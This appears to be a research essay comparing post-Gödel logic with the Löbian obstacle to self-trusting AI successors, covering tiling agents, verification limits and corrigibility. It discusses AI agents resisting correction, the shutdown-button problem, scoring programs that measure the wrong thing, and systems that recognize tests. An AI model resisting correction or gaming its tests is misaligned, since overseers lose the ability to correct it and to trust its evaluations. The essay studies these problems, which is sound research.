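MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), uses Gödel's second theorem to explain the Löbian obstacle. Soares and Fallenstein would like an agent to be able to argue that its own reasoning is sound and that a successor with similar reasoning is therefore sound too. Their historical model is computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one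 before, but a chess move does not. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealized player that searches the tree of possible moves. Soares and Fallenstein want a similar description for general intelligence. They don't mention Hilbert or the later work on consistency proofs.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on. Demski and Garrabrant compare their work to science and more applied safety research to engineering. They say they do not expect future AI systems to be "written in second-order logic". They suspect that researchers have the wrong basic concepts of agency, and that developers who build powerful systems with those concepts will be in a bad position.

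Two informal sources draw closer comparisons with logic. The online post *My take on agent foundations* doubts that anyone will build an AI out of separate modules for decision theory and logical induction. The hope expressed there is for formal definitions of vague notions, such as an agent's ability to avoid catastrophes, much as mathematical proof was given a formal definition. In an online discussion, a defender of MIRI's research imagined someone telling an early logician that people will be able to reason whether or not he formalizes logic. The defender agreed that this was true in a sense, but thought it had little bearing on whether logic was worth studying.

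Some logicians have connected their own work to AI, as Artemov does when he applies his consistency proof to it. Papers on self-improving programs, such as the one by Moser and colleagues, cite the Löbian obstacle as related work. But few writers explicitly compare the history of logic with reasoning agents, so anyone who wants to rely on that comparison has to build the case from the mathematics.

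### The case for the precedent

The two limits have the same mathematical source, since Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem each follow from the other. The responses also look alike, because people in both fields kept the theorem and changed something it depends on.

| What changed | In logic | For agents |
|---|---|---|
| The theory that supplies the proof | Gentzen's induction up to epsilon-zero | A parent with a stronger theory than its successor |
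| The statement to prove | T is consistent if S is | The world stays safe for κ steps |
| What counts as assurance | Selector proofs | Probabilities |
| The aim | Finding which axioms a theorem needs | Showing that an agent has no reason to modify itself |

A commenter on *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* made a similar point about Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft. The draft's partial solutions change both the logic and the conditions under which an agent acts.

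Researchers who study reasoning agents resemble the logicians more in how they responded than in the tools they used. Neither the fixed-point argument for self-describing probabilities nor the market in logical induction comes from ordinal analysis or relative consistency proofs. The precedent would be stronger if someone used one of the logicians' techniques to design an agent that could trust its successors in a new way.

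### Judging a theory and acting on it

A mathematician can accept PA because the natural numbers seem clear, or because Gentzen's argument is convincing, and doesn't have to justify this acceptance within PA. An agent's designers can accept the agent's theory in the same way. But a belief is useful to the agent only if it affects what the agent does. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* points out that people use formalizable reasoning every day without first proving it sound. But people can decide to trust a colleague on grounds they have never written down, while a program needs a definite procedure for deciding whether to build a successor.

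Acting on proofs also creates a difficulty that mathematicians don't have. A proof about numbers doesn't change the numbers, but an agent's proof about its own action can change which action it takes. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill and keeps the one it takes. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 leads to more money than taking the $10, and takes the $5 if it finds one and the $10 otherwise. One would expect it to take the $10. But let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing".

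1. Suppose that the agent's theory proves P. If the agent searches long enough, it finds such a proof and takes the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It doesn't take the $10. In formal logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so the second half of P is true too.
4. The theory can reproduce steps 1 to 3, so it proves □P → P.
5. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves P, and the agent takes the $5.

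Thinking for longer doesn't correct the mistake. The logicians' work on consistency helps little here, because in that work a theory's proofs don't cause anything to happen. The history is therefore a better guide to judging theories than to choosing actions.

A working example could settle the dispute over *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*. The example would need to describe an agent whose belief in its own soundness changes its decisions without becoming another axiom.

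### How long does the line of successors have to be?

Logicians who wanted to prove PA consistent needed only one step beyond PA. Those who went further, as Turing did, moved from weaker theories to stronger ones. They needed new grounds for each step, but they could stop whenever they liked. In the descending chain, agents move from stronger theories to weaker ones, and the chain has to end.

Fallenstein has explained in online discussions why a long line of machines matters. Suppose each machine builds the next, up to the millionth. The millionth is far more intelligent than the original designers and uses principles they don't understand, so they can't check its design in detail. They would like to argue that it is safe because a safe machine built it, and that the same was true of every machine before it. The first machine needs this argument too, since it can't understand the millionth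 either.

The descending chain is less of a problem, though, for a line of limited length. Designers who expect at most a million hand-overs can start with T1,000,000, or with a theory much further along the series to be safe. This adds little risk, because every theory in the series is sound if PA is. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also proposes a limited guarantee, replacing exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a bounded period.

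A limited line of successors is enough if the designers plan to re-examine the system after a fixed number of hand-overs. A guarantee for the indefinite future requires an unlimited line, and the history of logic contains no example of a theory that designers could use to approve an endless line of equally strong successors.

### True beliefs and stable goals

Hilbert could ask for consistency alone because a consistent theory that contains ordinary calculation proves only true universal equations. An agent's sentence Safe(a) is about the world, and its truth depends on whether the agent's description of the world is correct. According to *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026), mathematicians assume that their proof checkers and theories are sound and their definitions adequate, without re-examining this for every theorem. A proof that a program is safe depends on similar conditions,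 but the definition of "safe" for a new machine may be only a few weeks old, whereas people have used the definition of a prime number for centuries.

Soares and Fallenstein use an experiment to show how a description of a system can leave out something relevant. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported on a genetic algorithm that was meant to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a repeating signal. Its circuit instead used tracks on the circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A proof about the circuit alone would not have covered this behavior, even if the theory behind the proof was consistent.

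Consistency also doesn't determine what an agent wants. Demski and Garrabrant treat trusting a successor's reasoning and choosing its goals as separate parts of delegation. A goal that seems close to what people want can produce results they don't want when a capable agent pursues it. The successor may also struggle to work out what its parent wants. Demski and Garrabrant compare it to someone trying to help a toddler, whose wishes may not make sense given how the world works.

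Researchers could find out how much consistency matters in practice by checking whether each failure of a self-improving system was caused by a false theorem, a wrong description of the world or a badly chosen goal. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's experiment with invented tool calls, the scoring program measured the wrong thing, and no consistency proof would have prevented that. If most failures are of this kind, even a complete solution to the Löbian obstacle would prevent few of them.

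### Mistakes that nobody can repair

When Russell found a contradiction in Frege's system, mathematicians replaced the faulty axiom and kept their theorems. Soares and Fallenstein worry that people could not make a similar repair to an agent more intelligent than themselves. Such an agent might acquire new hardware, change its own software or create other agents, and it might have reasons to resist correction.

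Their agenda therefore also covers agents that tolerate their designers' mistakes. One test problem is to find goals that make an agent shut down when someone presses a button, but give it no reason to cause or prevent the press. Soares and Fallenstein knew of only a partial solution. A full solution would make the agents' situation more like that of mathematics, because people could stop a faulty successor and replace the part that went wrong, so there would be less need for a proof before building it.

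How much advance approval matters therefore depends on whether people can still correct a successor once it is more capable than they are. Developers could collect some evidence by giving a system a reason to avoid being replaced by an earlier version and watching what it does. Good behaviour in such a test would be weaker evidence about a later, more capable system, which might recognize the test.

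### Does the obstacle matter in practice?

A graduate student who had worked on AI and program verification challenged Fallenstein on this point in an online exchange. He proposed letting a program rewrite the part of itself that chooses actions whenever it had a proof that the new version was safe. The program could consider only new versions that are easy to check. For example, it could divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and record every transition that might occur between them. A computer can then check all the paths. This method would reject some safe changes, but the student didn't consider that a serious loss.

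Fallenstein replied that MIRI's work starts from this proposal, and that safe changes without proofs are not the source of the problem. The critic trusts the first program because he believes that whatever it proves safe is safe. The program needs the same principle to approve a successor that will also approve changes by proof, and this is where the Löbian obstacle arises. This reply seems right for successors that design further successors. The critic's method works if every successor is simple enough for its parent to check completely, but the parent then has to predict everything that matters about the successor's behaviour.

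To locate the disagreement, Fallenstein also suggested imagining a computer emulation of the critic's brain that makes billions of small changes to itself, trying to become more intelligent without losing its values. Fallenstein expected that if the emulation relied on ordinary careful reasoning, it would either go wrong or decide that it couldn't safely continue. To keep the total risk below 1% over a billion changes, each change would have to carry a risk of less than about 1 in 100 billion. Fallenstein promised to take the Löbian obstacle less seriously if someone made a convincing case that ordinary reasoning could achieve this. The limit is so strict partly because the emulation in the example can't undo a bad change. If it could notice one and restore an earlier copy of itself, it could accept far more risk at each step.

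Demski and Garrabrant have a separate argument against relying on tests alone. Suppose a program must print only 1s, and printing a 0 would be a disaster. Some programs print 1 for a very long time before their first 0. The longest such delay among programs of length L grows faster than any computable function of L, so no computable testing schedule is long enough for every program. The argument assumes that the testers can't understand the program's code, so better methods for inspecting trained systems would weaken it. It also doesn't show that training is likely to produce a program with such a delay.

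Other critics would keep part of the agent fixed. One commenter described a cake-baking robot in a box with a button it must never press. A safety module vetoes any plan that might lead the robot to press the button, including plans to rewrite its own code. The module could probably still approve a faster sorting routine, but the commenter asked whether it would approve the changes needed for significant improvement. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, applies a related idea to programs that modify themselves while running. Requiring a proof with every modification makes it possible to prove properties of the whole system.

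A similar suggestion is that a powerful AI could develop within a fixed learning procedure. Demski argued in response that if nobody knows what algorithm the learning has produced, nobody can rule out that it contains agents with their own views about self-improvement. Whether a fixed core is enough is partly an empirical question. Developers could measure how many useful changes and how many harmful ones a fixed checker approves as the system proposing them becomes more capable.

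Demski has nevertheless "lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling". Demski now prefers results about probabilities and expected value, and thinks it is better to prove safety properties of a whole system than to prove that each action is safe. So a leading researcher on tiling agrees with the critics that agents which act only on proofs are a poor model, but still considers trust between an agent and its later versions an important problem.

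A further objection is that trained networks don't act on proofs. *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI*, a personal research note, points out that a large language model is not a formal theory and that its "consistency" has no clear formal definition. Gödel's theorem therefore applies to it only when it works as a theorem prover. Soares and Fallenstein anticipated part of this objection in 2014 and replied that many of the obstacles carry over to early probabilistic logics. They added that an agent might want something like formal verification for its riskiest decisions, as engineers do for autopilot software, even if it mostly reasons in other ways.

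Logical induction has since weakened the first part of their reply, because an inductor can have a kind of trust in its later beliefs that Löb's theorem rules out for an agent that acts on proofs. The second part depends on how future systems will approve their successors. If they use formal proofs for the most dangerous changes, the obstacle applies to those decisions, but it does not apply in its original form to decisions based on tests and judgement.

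### When later results serve a different aim

Several logicians described their work after Gödel as a new version of Hilbert's program. Feferman called his work a "relativized" form of the program, and Bernays spoke of broadening proof theory. In *A Precise Explication of Hilbert's Program*, Simpson grants that such work has "great scientific value" but denies that it contributes to Hilbert's program, because it doesn't reduce mathematics to finitary reasoning.

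One could make the same charge against work on agents. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares wanted to ensure that an agent reasons reliably about its future versions, even if they are far more intelligent than it is. The 2025 tiling theorems give conditions under which an agent has no reason to modify itself. An overconfident agent could meet that standard because it wrongly believes that its later decisions will be good. The procrastination paradox is an extreme case. Demski and Garrabrant trace it to agents that trust their future selves without any reason.

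Researchers can reasonably change their aim if the old one was impossible or unnecessarily strict, but they should say which of the original benefits they have kept. One way to test a new result against the original aim is to take a parent agent that satisfies the theorem's assumptions and ask what it can reliably conclude about a particular successor whose decisions it can't foresee. The tiling theorem for UDT 1.1 achieves little by this test, because the agent makes all its decisions in advance.

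### When people read a theorem too broadly

Von Neumann concluded from Gödel's second theorem that no theory can prove its own consistency, which is the usual reading of the theorem. Artemov thinks this was the same kind of mistake as one von Neumann made in physics. In 1932 von Neumann published a theorem against hidden variables, which are unseen facts that would fix the result of every quantum measurement in advance. He assumed that the average of a sum of two quantities is the sum of their averages, even if nobody can measure both at once. This holds in quantum mechanics, but hidden values don't have to obey it. For example, measuring a particle's spin along a horizontal, vertical or diagonal direction gives +1 or −1, in suitable units. If hidden values had to add as von Neumann assumed, the diagonal value would be the sum of the other two divided by √2, which is 0 or about ±1.41, never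 ±1. Grete Hermann criticized von Neumann's assumption early on, and John Bell did so again in 1966.

The comparison with von Neumann is weaker than it looks. Artemov quotes the von Neumann story from Dennis Dieks, who presents it as "a standard history" and then disputes it, arguing that von Neumann never claimed to have ruled out every hidden-variable theory. The assumption Artemov attacks, that Con(PA) expresses the consistency of PA, is also much easier to defend than von Neumann's assumption about hidden values. Artemov reports that in the early 1970s Gödel told the logician Gerald Sacks that Hilbert's program was "very much alive", but we can't tell from this remark which version of the program Gödel meant. Chen, in *Whether Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Defeats Hilbert's Program?*, distinguishes three interpretations of the program and concludes that Gödel's theorem does defeat it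 as a program about knowledge.

Artemov's general warning still applies to recent work on AI. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses Gödel's and Rice's theorems, among others, to show that no algorithm can certify the safety of highly expressive AI systems infallibly, completely and tractably. It also proves that no algorithm can always tell whether a safety property will survive a system's next self-modification. But these results concern algorithms that must work for every system in a very broad class. As *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* points out, the lack of a general test for safety doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe. The results therefore matter less if designers can choose systems that are easy to verify than if they have to accept whatever training produces.

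The Löbian obstacle is more specific, because it can arise even when an agent considers an exact copy of itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* describes it as "forbidding full certification" of a successor, but this is correct only if the certifier's theory is no stronger than the successor's.
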